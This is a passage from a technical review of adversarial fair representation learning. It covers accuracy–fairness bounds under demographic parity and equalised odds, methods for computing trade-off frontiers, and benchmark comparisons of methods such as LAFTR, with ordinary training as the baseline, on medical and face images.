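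Klein and Nabi took all the rival scores in their main tables from earlier papers, and some were copied incorrectly. Their CIFAR-100 table gives loss reversal a target accuracy of 0.74 and a probe accuracy of 0.80, which are the same figures as in the loss-reversal row for German credit. The actual figures from 2019 are 71.3% and 15.4%. The method of Sarhan and colleagues has a target accuracy of 0.85 on Adult in one table and 0.79 in another, because the two tables draw on different sources. On Yale B, the same method is listed with a target (identity) accuracy of 0.84, below the 0.89 of both adversarial methods, but Sarhan and colleagues report that it had the best target accuracy of all the methods they compared.

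On Adult, Klein and Nabi report an accuracy of 0.62 for their own probe, five points below always answering "man". They count this as the best result in the column, but like the 65.5% from 2019, it indicates a weak probe. On the same data, their method had a demographic parity gap of 13 points and an equalised odds gap of 5. The table with those gaps doesn't include loss reversal or plain entropy.

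No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared loss reversal with an entropy objective under one protocol. For a sensitive attribute with two groups, the results from 2019 and 2021 are consistent enough that a new comparison would probably find another tie, so the choice can depend on convenience, such as whether some records lack a group label. For an attribute with many groups, the better objective is still unclear. Plain entropy looks like the weakest choice. Focal entropy clearly improves on it, but needs some measure of which classes are similar, taken from the labels, a pretrained model or scores computed during training. Loss reversal needs no such measure, but nobody has yet reported its results in the network where focal entropy reached 82%.

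## When does fairness have to cost accuracy?

Demographic parity must reduce accuracy when the groups have different rates of positive labels and those labels are treated as correct. The unavoidable loss depends only on the labels, so no training objective can reduce it. Equalised odds does not by itself force such a loss. Much of the accuracy loss in trained models has other causes, such as inputs that predict Y only when combined with S, or a trade-off weight λ that is set too high.

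### A floor under the errors

Zhao and Gordon proved the limit for demographic parity in 2019. Let p_A and p_B be the groups' rates of positive labels, r_A and r_B their rates of positive predictions, and e_A and e_B their error rates. Each error changes a group's number of positives by one, so |p_A − r_A| is at most e_A, and the same holds for group B. The distance from p_A to p_B is never longer than a detour through r_A and r_B (the triangle inequality):

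|p_A − p_B| ≤ |p_A − r_A| + |r_A − r_B| + |r_B − p_B| ≤ e_A + |r_A − r_B| + e_B

Demographic parity makes the middle term zero, which leaves

e_A + e_B ≥ |p_A − p_B|

In the invented population of 1,000 people, 30% of group A and 10% of group B have positive labels. If a classifier predicts positives at the same rate in both groups, its error rates for the two groups must therefore sum to at least 20%. The groups are equally large, so the average error is at least 10%, or 100 people. The equal-rate classifier made exactly 100 errors, which is the minimum possible.

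The bound does not determine how the errors are split between the groups. A classifier that accepts 50 people from each group can classify everyone in group B correctly but miss 100 qualified people in group A. One that accepts 150 from each can classify everyone in group A correctly but wrongly accept 100 people in group B. Any common acceptance rate between these two can give the same total of 100 errors. However the errors are split, at least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more.

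This loss of accuracy can be hard to see in the overall error when one group is small. If group A had 950 members and group B had 50, a classifier could accept 30% of each group, classify everyone in group A correctly and make 10 errors in group B. The overall error would be 1%, but group B's would be 20%.

Allowing a parity gap lowers the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates by the size of the gap. In the example, a gap of 5 percentage points lowers the minimum to 0.15. For features Z, the bound uses the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z instead of the parity gap, because no classifier on Z can have a larger parity gap than that distance.

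### The same limit in bits

A similar limit applies to the information in the features. If Z is independent of S, then

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y,S) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;Y|S) = I(Z;Y|S) ≤ H(Y|S) = H(Y) − I(Y;S)

The first step holds because Y and S together contain at least as much information about Z as Y alone. The second splits that information into I(Z;S), which is zero because Z and S are independent, and I(Z;Y|S). The last holds because I(Z;Y|S) cannot exceed H(Y|S), the uncertainty about Y that remains once the group is known. In the example, H(Y) is 0.722 bits and I(Y;S) is 0.047 bits, so fair features can hold at most 0.722 − 0.047 = 0.675 bits about the label.

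The real loss is larger. Reaching the ceiling would require Z to be independent of S within each value of Y as well as overall, and features with both properties contain no information about Y. The best feature for this population has three values:

| Value of Z | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High | 50 people, all positive | 50 people, all positive |
| Middle | 100 people, all positive | 100 people, all negative |
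| Low | 350 people, all negative | 350 people, all negative |

Each value is equally common in both groups, so Z is independent of S. The label is uncertain only for the 200 people in the middle, half of whom are positive, so H(Y|Z) is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 bits. No feature independent of S can have a lower H(Y|Z). Because entropy is concave, splitting the values of Z until each group has only one label at each value never raises H(Y|Z). Group A has 20 points more positives, so at least 20% of people must then be at values where the groups' labels differ.

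The equal-rate prediction loses 0.432 bits, more than twice as much as the three-valued feature, but a yes-or-no classifier built on the three-valued feature still makes at least 100 errors. The three-valued feature scores better than the true label on the adversarial objective once λ exceeds about 4.3, compared with about 9 for the equal-rate prediction. An encoder can produce the three-valued feature only if it can tell the groups apart, because the feature gives the same code to positives from group A and negatives from group B.

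Neither proof refers to how the encoder was trained. Loss reversal, the entropy objective and methods without an adversary all face the same limits.

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, derive a related bound for privacy, where a user shares data for one purpose and does not want the recipient to infer, say, their age. They measure leakage by the attacker's advantage, a, which for an unrestricted attacker is the total variation distance. Their bound is

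e_A + e_B ≥ ½ · (d − √a)²

Here d² is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' label distributions, which is the average divergence of each distribution from their midpoint. The bound applies when a is at most d². In the example d² is 0.047, so even at zero advantage the bound gives 2.3%, compared with 20% from Zhao and Gordon. At an advantage of 2 points, the figures are 0.3% and 18%.

They prefer the divergence to I(Y;S) because mutual information becomes tiny when one group is rare. If group B were 5% of the population, I(Y;S) would fall from 0.047 to 0.008 bits, although B's labels would differ from A's as much as before. Zhao and Gordon's bound also doesn't shrink when one group is rare, and it is much stronger here.

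The same paper also gives a lower bound of H(S|Z) / (2 · log₂(6 / H(S|Z))) on an attacker's error in guessing S. When the features equal the true label, this bound is 18%, but the best attacker is wrong 40% of the time. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues replace H(S|Z) with the trained adversary's loss, which is never lower than H(S|Z), so the reported guarantees may be too high.

### What equalised odds costs

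A perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds however much the groups' label rates differ, so unequal label rates alone force no loss.

Real classifiers are imperfect, and equalised odds does cost something when Y is harder to predict in one group. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, measured this by a rule's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect rule and 0 for a useless one. They computed the best value that any threshold on a model's score achieves in each group:

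| Data and groups | Easier group | Harder group |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | 0.730 | 0.633 |
| COMPAS, Black and white defendants | 0.369 | 0.306 |
| California census income, white and non-white | 0.644 | 0.636 |

Under exact equalised odds, the best value both groups could share equalled the harder group's value on all 30 combinations of dataset and random split, so the easier group came down to that level and the harder group lost nothing. The reduction is about 0.10 on Adult and almost nothing in California.

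Asking for both definitions at once is more expensive. Let ε be the demographic parity gap and ρ the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that in each group

|true-positive rate − false-positive rate| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p_A − p_B|

The perfect classifier in the example is exactly on this limit, with ε = 0.2, ρ = 0 and a score of 1. Halving its parity gap while keeping exact equalised odds lowers the highest allowed score to 0.5. A classifier can reach that score by accepting each positive person with probability one half and rejecting everyone else, which makes 100 errors. Without equalised odds, 50 errors would be enough to halve the gap, and 100 would remove it completely.

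### Losses with other causes

Accuracy can also fall when the same input carries information about both Y and S. Suppose Y and S are independent coin flips and the only input is their sum, which is 0, 1 or 2. An ordinary classifier predicts Y = 0 when the sum is 0, predicts Y = 1 when it is 2, and guesses when it is 1, for 75% accuracy. People in group 0 have sums of 0 or 1, and people in group 1 have sums of 1 or 2. Z can therefore have the same distribution in both groups only if the encoder treats 0 and 2 alike, and then Y cannot be predicted from Z better than by chance. Accuracy falls to 50%, although the groups have equal label rates and the floor is zero. If the encoder also received S, it could subtract S from the sum and recover Y exactly without leaking S.

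A λ that is too high is a more ordinary cause. Zhao and Gordon trained a network on Adult with an adversary on the last hidden layer, at four weights:

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Demographic parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 0.275 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.278 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 3.2 |
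| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 2.8 |

Raising the weight to 5 closed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Raising it to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points but closed the gap by only 0.4 points more. Zhao and Gordon present these results as confirmation of their theory, but the theory does not explain the losses. The label rates on Adult are 31.0% and 11.3%, so exact parity would require the error rates to sum to at least 0.197, and the ordinary network's already summed to 0.275. The bound limits how accurate a fair classifier can be, but it does not imply that an imperfect classifier must become less accurate, because it may be possible to rearrange the errors it already makes.

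The difference between the two groups' error rates fell only slightly, from 11.5 points to 11.2. Zhao and Gordon prove that hiding S is enough to make the error rates similar if the same decision rule is close to the best one for both groups and the labels contain little noise. They attribute the small change on Adult to noise in the data and to a difference between the two groups' best rules.

The two adversarial objectives may respond differently to a large λ. In their privacy experiments, Zhao and colleagues ran several methods with the same network structure, ten times each, on Adult and on a face photograph dataset. Gradient reversal and the entropy objective were both among the best at hiding the attribute. At large λ, the entropy objective lost much more accuracy and sometimes trained unstably, while gradient reversal was usually steadier. This is evidence against Roy and Boddeti's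 claim that the entropy objective is more stable. But loss reversal with alternating updates also lost much accuracy at large λ, so the update scheme seems to matter as well as the objective. The same λ also pushes the encoder more or less strongly depending on the objective, so equal values are not strictly comparable.

Fairness can also reduce accuracy when one group is small. Chouldechova and Roth give the example of predicting college performance from SAT scores when the majority hires tutors and reports only its best score, while the minority does neither. The same score then means different things in the two groups. A single rule that ignores the group and minimises average error will fit the majority, because the majority contributes most of the errors. Any adjustment towards the minority raises the average error, unless the model can use a different rule for each group.

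The adversary also has little data on small groups. If a group is 5% of the data and 10% of its members have positive labels, 73% of batches of 64 contain no positive example from that group. An adversary that receives Y has to learn about those examples from the remaining batches, and the noise in its estimates reaches the encoder. Collecting more data on the small group helps with both problems, but changing λ does not.

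### When the cost disappears or reverses

Fairness and accuracy do not conflict when S is unrelated to Y and the encoder can separate them, as with the direction of the light in a photograph of a face. Fairness can even raise accuracy if the training labels are biased, or if Y and S are less closely related in deployment than in the training data.

The running example shows how biased labels can reverse the result. Suppose that 30% of both groups truly deserve a positive label, but the records miss 100 of the 150 deserving people in group B. The recorded rates are then 30% and 10%, as before. Compare a classifier that reproduces the records with one that accepts the truly deserving people in both groups:

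| Classifier | Errors against the records | Errors against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the records | 0 | 100 |
| Accepts the 150 deserving people in each group | 100 | 0 |

A test on the recorded labels shows accuracy falling from 100% to 90%, while true accuracy rises from 90% to 100%.

Parity alone does not bring this improvement, because the classifier must also accept the right 100 people. If it accepts 100 more members of group B at random from the 450 it had rejected, about 22 of them will be deserving. It wrongly accepts the other 78 and still misses 78 deserving people, so its true errors rise from 100 to about 156. Equal rates help if the inputs relate to the true label in the same way in both groups, because the model can then apply to group B what it learned from group A's more complete records.

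A change in the data after training can also reverse the result. Suppose Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and S matches Y for 90% of people in the training data. Another input, g, matches Y for 80% of people, independently of S given Y. The most accurate classifier on the training data predicts S whenever S and g disagree, so it is right 90% of the time. If S matches Y only half the time in later use, that classifier's accuracy falls to 50%. A classifier that uses only g is right 80% of the time in both settings, so it is 10 points less accurate on data like the training set and 30 points more accurate on the new data.

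The feature g satisfies equalised odds but not demographic parity, because in the training data it is related to S through Y. An adversary that does not receive Y would therefore push the encoder to discard g too, much as it does with class information on CIFAR-10S.

These examples support an objection to the whole idea of a trade-off, which Chouldechova and Roth raised in 2018. They pointed out that its size depends on which labels count as the truth. The loss of accuracy is visible at once, but any gain depends on believing that one should not replicate the observed world accurately. Correcting the data also requires an assumption about how the bias arose, which the data often cannot confirm. Dutta and colleagues took the idea further in 2020. According to *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2021), they construct an ideal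 representation that goes beyond the input data, is perfectly fair and loses nothing on the target task. This shows that an ideal without a trade-off exists, but not that the actual population resembles it.

*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) calls equalised odds the more pragmatic goal because it does not force a model to sacrifice accuracy. The same objection applies here, because in the example with missing records, the classifier that reproduces the records has no measured equalised odds gap but rejects 100 deserving people in group B.

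### Calculating the frontier

Training many adversarial models to find the trade-off frontier is an unreliable way to tell how much of a model's accuracy loss was necessary, since a poor result may only mean that training went badly. Calculating the frontier directly avoids this problem.

The closed-form method of Sadeghi and colleagues from 2019 is one such calculation. Its weakness is that its adversary, a linear regression, detects only changes in the average of S. The 2021 paper by Sadeghi and colleagues illustrates this with a hidden random number u, whose distribution is roughly a bell curve around zero. Some of the inputs are cosines of u, and the matching parts of S are sines of u. The cosine depends on the size of u but not its sign, so the average of S given the input is always zero. The input nearly determines how far S is from zero, but an adversary trained with squared error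 can do no better than predict zero every time, so it gives the encoder no signal.

Their remedy is a measure that compares each feature with many functions of S instead of S alone:

Dep(Z,S) = Σ_j Σ_β Cov(Z_j, β(S))²

Z_j is the j-th feature, and β runs over a set of functions, supplied by a kernel, that can approximate any function of S. The encoder then solves

max (encoder) (1 − λ) · Dep(Z,Y) − λ · Dep(Z,S)

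with the constraint that the features are close to uncorrelated, each with a variance near 1. The solution comes from a single eigenvalue problem. Each eigenvector defines one feature, and its eigenvalue is the feature's contribution to the objective. The encoder keeps the features whose eigenvalues are not negative, so the calculation also determines how many features to use. There is no game to destabilise, and solving the problem again for each λ traces out the frontier.

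The solution is optimal only among encoders built from kernels, and only for this particular measure of dependence. The measure transforms S but not Z, so it detects every kind of dependence only if the features and the functions of S are roughly jointly normal. The paper argues that this holds when a few features summarise high-dimensional data. The example with sines and cosines is also weaker evidence against ordinary fair training than it looks, because for group labels, an adversary with cross-entropy loss estimates the full distribution p(s|z) and so in principle detects any dependence.

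Sadeghi and colleagues compared the kernel solution with adversarial training on an artificial example, two sets of US census records and celebrity photographs. The census task was to predict employment while hiding age. They used 70 values of λ and five random seeds for the neural networks. The kernel solution was stable and covered nearly the whole frontier on all but one dataset, the New York census records. Adversarial training varied widely between runs on the census records and covered only a small part of the frontier on the artificial example. On the photographs, where both attributes are categories, the simpler 2019 method did as well as the kernel solution.

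In one test, deleting age from the inputs of the Washington State census records made the trade-off slightly worse. The encoder had less information to cancel the effect of age, so this is what the example with the sum of Y and S would suggest.

Dehdashtian and colleagues extended the calculation in 2024 to raw images and equalised odds. Their method, U-FaTE, alternates between training a neural network by gradient descent and solving an eigenvalue problem for the final layer. They estimate a label-space frontier, which is the best trade-off achievable given only how Y and S are related, and a data-space frontier, which is the best achievable from the inputs X in a particular dataset. Performance between the two frontiers would need more or better data.

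For equalised odds, accuracy on the label-space frontier stays almost at 100% as the fairness requirement tightens, as expected from the argument about the perfect classifier. On celebrity photographs and census records, accuracy on the data-space frontier was about 20 points lower than this where the requirement was loose and about 40 points lower where it was strict. The extra 20-point loss under the strict requirement is due to imperfect inputs, and better data might reduce it.

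### How far adversarial training falls short

The clearest numbers come from FairFace, a collection of face photographs. Dehdashtian and colleagues trained models to predict sex while hiding race, which has seven groups in the data. They found no trade-off on this task, so an ideal method could be fair without losing accuracy. The table gives gaps in points, and the equalised odds gap here is the average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates instead of their sum.

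| Fairness goal | Adversarial training: accuracy | Adversarial training: gap | Estimated frontier: accuracy | Estimated frontier: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal true-positive rates | 93.4% | 1.3 | 96.2% | 0.3 |
| Equalised odds | 91.6% | 3.0 | 97.9% | 1.1 |
| Demographic parity | 92.5% | 6.1 | 94.4% | 3.1 |

Adversarial training was 2 to 6 points less accurate than the estimated data-space frontier and had larger gaps. Two other methods also fell short of the frontier: a penalty based on HSIC, with 91.0% to 93.4% accuracy, and the method of *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021), with 92.9% to 93.4%. The paper's table does not include the entropy objective, so there is no comparable figure for its distance from the frontier.

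The estimated shortfall could be too large or too small. Dehdashtian and colleagues fitted the frontier on all the data, with no separate test set, which tends to put it above what any model could achieve on new photographs. But U-FaTE isn't guaranteed to find the best solution, so the true frontier could be higher. A few models pretrained on much larger image collections did better than the data-space frontier for equalised odds, which is possible because they had learned from extra data.

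Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) later estimated the frontier for score-based decisions on Adult, COMPAS and the California census data. In each group, their rule draws its threshold at random from a list. All the rates are averages over thresholds, so finding how often to use each threshold is a linear program, which software can solve exactly. The solution is the most informative rule for a given limit on ε + ρ. The rule needs to know each person's group.

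They also trained three kinds of fair encoder, one of them adversarial, at a range of fairness weights, with a logistic regression on the features. Most of the results were well below the theoretical limit. Part of this shortfall arises because the logistic regression accepted anyone with a predicted probability above one half. That rule is sensible for accuracy but poor for maximising the difference between true-positive and false-positive rates when positive labels are rare. The ordinary logistic regression that Zhang and colleagues trained on Adult in 2018, without a fairness term, scored about 0.53 for women and 0.54 for men on this measure, while the best thresholds reach 0.63 for women and 0.73 for men.

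A further test supports this explanation. Matsui Smola and Smola applied the linear program to scores computed from each encoder's features instead of the raw inputs. At its best setting, the adversarial encoder kept 95% of the achievable signal on Adult and essentially all of it on the other two datasets. Most of the shortfall at those settings therefore probably arose in the step from features to decisions. The result does not show that the features hid S, because the program was given each person's group.

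## Do these methods beat a well-tuned ordinary model?

These methods usually do not beat a well-tuned ordinary model. In two large comparisons on images, researchers tuned ordinary training as carefully as the fairness methods, and the adversarial methods did not reliably beat it on accuracy or on the gaps between groups. Better model selection and data augmentation, which don't need an adversary, often helped at least as much.

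### Eleven methods on medical images

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compares 11 methods, including ordinary training, on ten datasets of medical images such as chest X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. The comparison covers over 7,000 models trained to detect disease, with age, sex, race or skin type as S. Of the 11 methods, LAFTR and CFair are forms of loss reversal. Learning Not to Learn (LNL; Kim and colleagues) adds an entropy term to loss reversal, while ODR (Sarhan and colleagues) has an entropy term but no real adversary.

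Zong and colleagues ran 20 trials of each method with different settings for each combination of dataset and attribute, and averaged the reported scores over three random seeds. They ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 11 on overall AUC, AUC in the worst-off group, and the AUC gap between the best-off and worst-off groups. The table gives average ranks over 18 combinations. For comparison, it includes SWAD, which averages the network's weights over many training steps and never uses S.

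| Method | Overall AUC | AUC in worst-off group | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.63 | 5.12 | 5.64 |
| LAFTR | 5.25 | 4.55 | 5.58 |
| CFair | 6.22 | 6.60 | 6.38 |
| LNL | 7.80 | 7.05 | 5.64 |
| ODR | 4.74 | 4.79 | 5.71 |
| SWAD | 2.80 | 2.79 | 6.41 |

LAFTR and ODR did about as well as ordinary training on all three measures. CFair did somewhat worse, and LNL did much worse on the two measures of accuracy. None of the ten alternatives beat ordinary training by a statistically significant margin on any measure.

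That result is weaker than it sounds, because the test could hardly have detected a winner. Zong and colleagues used the Nemenyi test, which compares average ranks. With 11 methods and 18 combinations, two methods differ significantly only if their average ranks are about 3.6 apart. To beat ordinary training significantly on overall AUC, a method would have needed an average rank of about 1.1, which means coming first almost every time, and even SWAD did not manage that. The ranks are stronger evidence against a large, general advantage for the adversarial methods than against a small or occasional one.

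The ranks also weight every combination equally, so PAPILA, with 420 eye photographs, counts as much as MIMIC-CXR, with 370,955 chest X-rays. When S is age, the PAPILA test set contains only about three diseased eyes from the younger group, so the AUC gap there is mostly noise.

The AUC gap also differs somewhat from the gap these methods try to close. If the scores satisfy equalised odds, the AUC is the same in both groups, but equal AUCs do not guarantee equalised odds. If group B's scores have the same pattern as group A's but are all 0.2 lower, the AUCs are equal, yet fewer people in group B get a positive prediction at any single threshold. An adversary that removed this shift would improve equalised odds without changing the AUC gap that Zong and colleagues ranked.

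### The rule for choosing a model

Tuning produces many models, and someone has to pick one. Zong and colleagues found that the choice of rule mattered more than most of the fairness methods. In this invented example, three models come from the same method with different settings, and 80% of people belong to group A:

| Model | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Overall accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
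| 1 | 90% | 80% | 88.0% | 10 |
| 2 | 88% | 84% | 87.2% | 4 |
| 3 | 85% | 85% | 85.0% | 0 |

Choosing by overall accuracy selects model 1. The distance-to-optimal rule takes the best accuracy any model reached in each group, here 90% and 85%, and picks the model closest to that pair, which is model 2. The minimax Pareto rule discards any model that another model beats in one group and matches or beats in the other, then picks the one with the highest accuracy in its worst-off group, which is model 3. The accuracy gap between the groups can therefore be 10 points or zero depending on the selection rule, even without a fairness method.

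On real data the effect was smaller but fairly consistent. For ordinary training, switching from the best overall score to the minimax Pareto rule raised the worst-off group's AUC in 14 of the 18 combinations, and by about one point on average across all 18. Overall AUC fell by a little over half a point. The gain for the worst-off group was statistically significant, whereas no fairness method gave that group a statistically significant gain over ordinary training.

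The rule used to select models matters when reading older papers. If researchers select their own method by its fairness and the baseline by its accuracy, some of the method's apparent fairness gain comes from the selection rule. Zong and colleagues found no stated rule in five of the 17 papers and benchmarks they reviewed.

### Separate tuning for every method

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tuned more extensively in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. Their benchmark, NH-Fair, compares ordinary training with 13 fairness and data-handling methods on seven image datasets. Each method had 100 to 200 tuning trials per dataset, including different learning rates and two optimisers, and the reported scores are averages over five runs. LAFTR is the only one of these methods with an adversary that predicts S.

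The table compares LAFTR with ordinary training. For HAM10000 and Fitz17k, two sets of skin images, it shows AUC instead of accuracy. The second gap is the demographic parity gap.

| Dataset and S | Accuracy or AUC, ordinary | Accuracy or AUC, LAFTR | Accuracy or AUC gap, ordinary | Accuracy or AUC gap, LAFTR | Parity gap, ordinary | Parity gap, LAFTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 86.57 ± 0.18 | 86.55 ± 0.19 | 6.76 | 6.93 | 32.8 | 33.1 |
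| UTKFace, race | 92.75 ± 0.54 | 93.17 ± 0.27 | 2.26 | 2.61 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| FairFace, gender | 66.76 ± 0.21 | 66.44 ± 0.78 | 0.87 | 1.76 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Facet, gender | 67.55 ± 0.37 | 70.74 ± 7.49 | 4.31 | 2.82 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| HAM10000, age | 88.35 ± 1.83 | 86.71 ± 1.79 | 4.11 | 6.18 | 17.8 | 9.0 |
| Fitz17k, skin type | 89.74 ± 1.00 | 90.95 ± 0.50 | 2.92 | 2.87 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Waterbirds, background | 85.63 ± 1.36 | 85.72 ± 1.48 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 22.3 | 22.5 |

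LAFTR's largest gain in accuracy, on Facet, probably comes from one lucky run. Four runs at 67.4%, the level of ordinary training, and one at 84.1% would give exactly the reported average and spread. Facet is also a poor test of any method. The task is to say whether a person's face is visible, and always answering "no" is right about 67% of the time, so ordinary training learned almost nothing.

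HAM10000 is the only dataset where LAFTR clearly changed the predictions. It cut the parity gap from 17.8 to 9.0 points but lowered AUC by 1.6 points, which hurt both age groups. Switching the optimiser in ordinary training from SGD to Adam also cut the parity gap, to 12.3 points, and lowered AUC to 86.47. LAFTR's trials included both optimisers, so part of its reduction in the parity gap could have come from Adam.

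Across the benchmark, the optimiser affected accuracy and fairness more than batch size or network depth did, causing the largest variation in 23 of 35 pairs of dataset and measure. Tan and colleagues conclude that using the same optimiser for every method can make comparisons unfair, and their results support this.

The benchmark may still underestimate LAFTR. Tan and colleagues drew the weights on its classification and fairness losses between 0.1 and 1, so the fairness loss was weighted at most ten times as heavily as the classification loss. Their selection rule compared accuracy or AUC in each group and did not reward a smaller parity gap, so it would tend to reject a model that hid S strongly. On CelebA, LAFTR left the parity gap at 33 points, while a penalty called MCDP cut it to 7 points with accuracy of 80.3%. NH-Fair is therefore a better test of whether LAFTR can help without lowering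 any group's accuracy than of how well it can hide S.

Data augmentation did best by that standard. RandAugment applies random changes such as rotations and shifts to the training images and doesn't use S. It had a higher average accuracy or AUC than ordinary training on all seven datasets, by 0.15 to 1.6 points. Whether it also improved fairness, as Tan and colleagues say, depends on the measure. The gap in accuracy or AUC between the groups widened slightly on five of the seven datasets, because the better-off group gained more.

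LAFTR was also the slowest method. A round of training, validation and testing took 85 seconds on average, compared with 58 for ordinary training and 59 for RandAugment.

### Closing a gap by levelling down

A gap between two groups can close because the worse-off group improves or because the better-off group gets worse, which philosophers call levelling down. According to Zong and colleagues, Zietlow and colleagues (2022) found that levelling down was the usual result when large image models were trained for equal performance, and that both groups often ended up worse than before. Zhang and colleagues (2018) reported a smaller gap in missed high earners on the Adult dataset, but this too was mostly levelling down.

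Detecting levelling down requires comparing each group's score with the score the same group gets from a well-tuned ordinary model, because the gap alone is not enough to identify it. Tan and colleagues define "fairness without harm" as requiring that the new model's error in each group be no higher than the ordinary model's. The table counts the test sets on which each of the four possible outcomes occurred. GapReg and MCDP add a penalty for group differences directly to the loss.

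| Change from ordinary training | LAFTR | GapReg | MCDP | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups do better | 3 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Worse-off group gains, better-off group loses | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both groups do worse | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Better-off group gains, worse-off group loses | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

LAFTR helped both groups on UTKFace, Facet and Fitz17k, and harmed both on HAM10000. On the other three datasets it helped the better-off group and harmed the other, although some of these changes were only about 0.1 points. GapReg is the clearest case of levelling down. It narrowed the gap in accuracy or AUC on five datasets, and it worsened results for both groups on five.

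On HAM10000, MCDP narrowed the AUC gap between the age groups from 4.1 to 3.1 points, but AUC fell for both groups, from 84.7 to 80.3 for the worse-off group and from 88.8 to 83.4 for the better-off group. The parity gap fell to 0.4 points and the equalised odds gap to at most 1 point, so the gaps alone would make the method look misleadingly good.

MCDP's model probably calls almost every lesion benign, which is right for 86% of them but misses most of the cancers. The evidence is a limit that Matsui Smola and Smola proved on models that satisfy both kinds of fairness. In Zong and colleagues' version of the data, malignant lesions are about 21 percentage points more common in the older group. With fairness gaps as small as MCDP's, the true-positive rate can then be at most about 7 points above the false-positive rate, compared with 100 points for a perfect classifier.

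Validation results are only a rough guide to test results. LAFTR's validation outcome matched its test outcome on three of the seven datasets, while RandAugment's matched on all seven.

Zong and colleagues suggest that the right measure depends on the decision. When a hospital allocates a fixed number of intensive-care beds, giving more to one group leaves fewer for another, so the gap between groups matters. But a worse diagnosis for one patient does not improve anyone else's. They therefore recommend judging diagnostic models by the worst-off group's score, which levelling down can never improve. That seems right, though a hospital would still want to know about a large gap, since it may point to missing data or a faulty scanner.

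### Testing at another hospital

Hospitals often use models that others trained on different patients. Zong and colleagues tested this by moving models between two large collections of chest X-rays, in both directions, and from brain scans made with 1.5 tesla magnets to scans made with stronger 3 tesla magnets. They did no further training on the new data.

| Method | Overall AUC | AUC in worst-off group | AUC gap |
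|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.81 | 3.88 | 5.94 |
| LAFTR | 5.38 | 6.38 | 8.19 |
| CFair | 7.00 | 7.19 | 6.25 |
| LNL | 7.62 | 7.88 | 4.19 |
| ODR | 5.06 | 5.12 | 4.81 |
| SWAD | 1.38 | 1.75 | 6.00 |

These ranks are averages over eight combinations. LAFTR had ranked level with ordinary training on the AUC gap when the test data came from the same source. On the new data it ranked last of 11 methods, with an average gap of 3.3 points against 2.5 for ordinary training. Most of the loss was on the brain scans, where its overall AUC was 79.9 against 89.5 for ordinary training with age as S, and 79.4 against 84.3 with sex as S. The differences on the chest X-rays were much smaller.

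LNL ranked best on the gap and close to last on the other two measures. On the brain scans with sex as S, it had the same gap as ordinary training, 0.24 points. But its worst-off group had an AUC of 62, compared with 84 under ordinary training.

Again, none of the methods beat ordinary training significantly, but here the test could not have detected one that did. With eight combinations, two average ranks must differ by about 5.3 to be significantly different. Ordinary training ranked 3.81 on overall AUC, so even a method that came first every time would not have differed enough. The brain scans also come from a small collection, with fewer than 200 scans from the stronger magnets. The evidence is therefore too weak to show that loss reversal makes fairness worse on new data, but it is a reason to measure the gap again at each new hospital rather than assume it stays closed.

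SWAD, which does not use S, ranked first in both settings on AUC overall and for the worst-off group. Zong and colleagues think this may be because SWAD assumes nothing about the source of the bias. They say most fairness methods address one source, while real datasets have several, such as rare groups, wrong labels and images that are harder to read.

### Adjusting a finished model

Adversarial training usually means retraining the whole model. Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, apply the same idea to a model that already exists. They leave the model f as it is and train a small second model g, the adjuster, which adds a correction to f's output. If Ŷ is the original prediction, the adjuster solves

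min (adjuster) L(Ŷ + g, Ŷ) + λ · L_a(Ŷ + g)

The first term keeps the corrected prediction close to the original one. The second, L_a, is minus the loss of an adversary that predicts S from the corrected output. Zhang and colleagues' method also uses loss reversal with an adversary on the output, but with the true labels instead of the original predictions.

The adjuster doesn't need the true labels as long as the original model's probabilities are right. Suppose ten people have identical inputs, three of them have positive labels, and the original model gives each of them a probability of 30%. If a fairer model gives all ten a probability p, its total loss on the true labels is −(3 · ln p + 7 · ln(1 − p)). Its total loss against the original predictions is −10 · (0.3 · ln p + 0.7 · ln(1 − p)), which is the same number. The adjuster therefore measures correctly how much each change affects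 the loss. If the original model had given them a probability of 20%, the adjuster would be using the wrong target.

Eberhard and colleagues prove that the adjuster and full adversarial training give identical predictions when all the models are linear regressions and L_a is convex. The same reasoning covers logistic regression without regularisation, because its errors are also uncorrelated with its inputs. For other classifiers, they assume that both methods reach the best possible solution and the same L_a. The adjuster's extra loss on the training data is then at most

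Σ (original model's probability − label) · (adjuster's correction − adversarial training's correction)

with both corrections measured from the original model's output. The sum is near zero if the original model's errors are unrelated to the difference between the two corrections, and they report that this was nearly true in practice. The bound does not cover new data.

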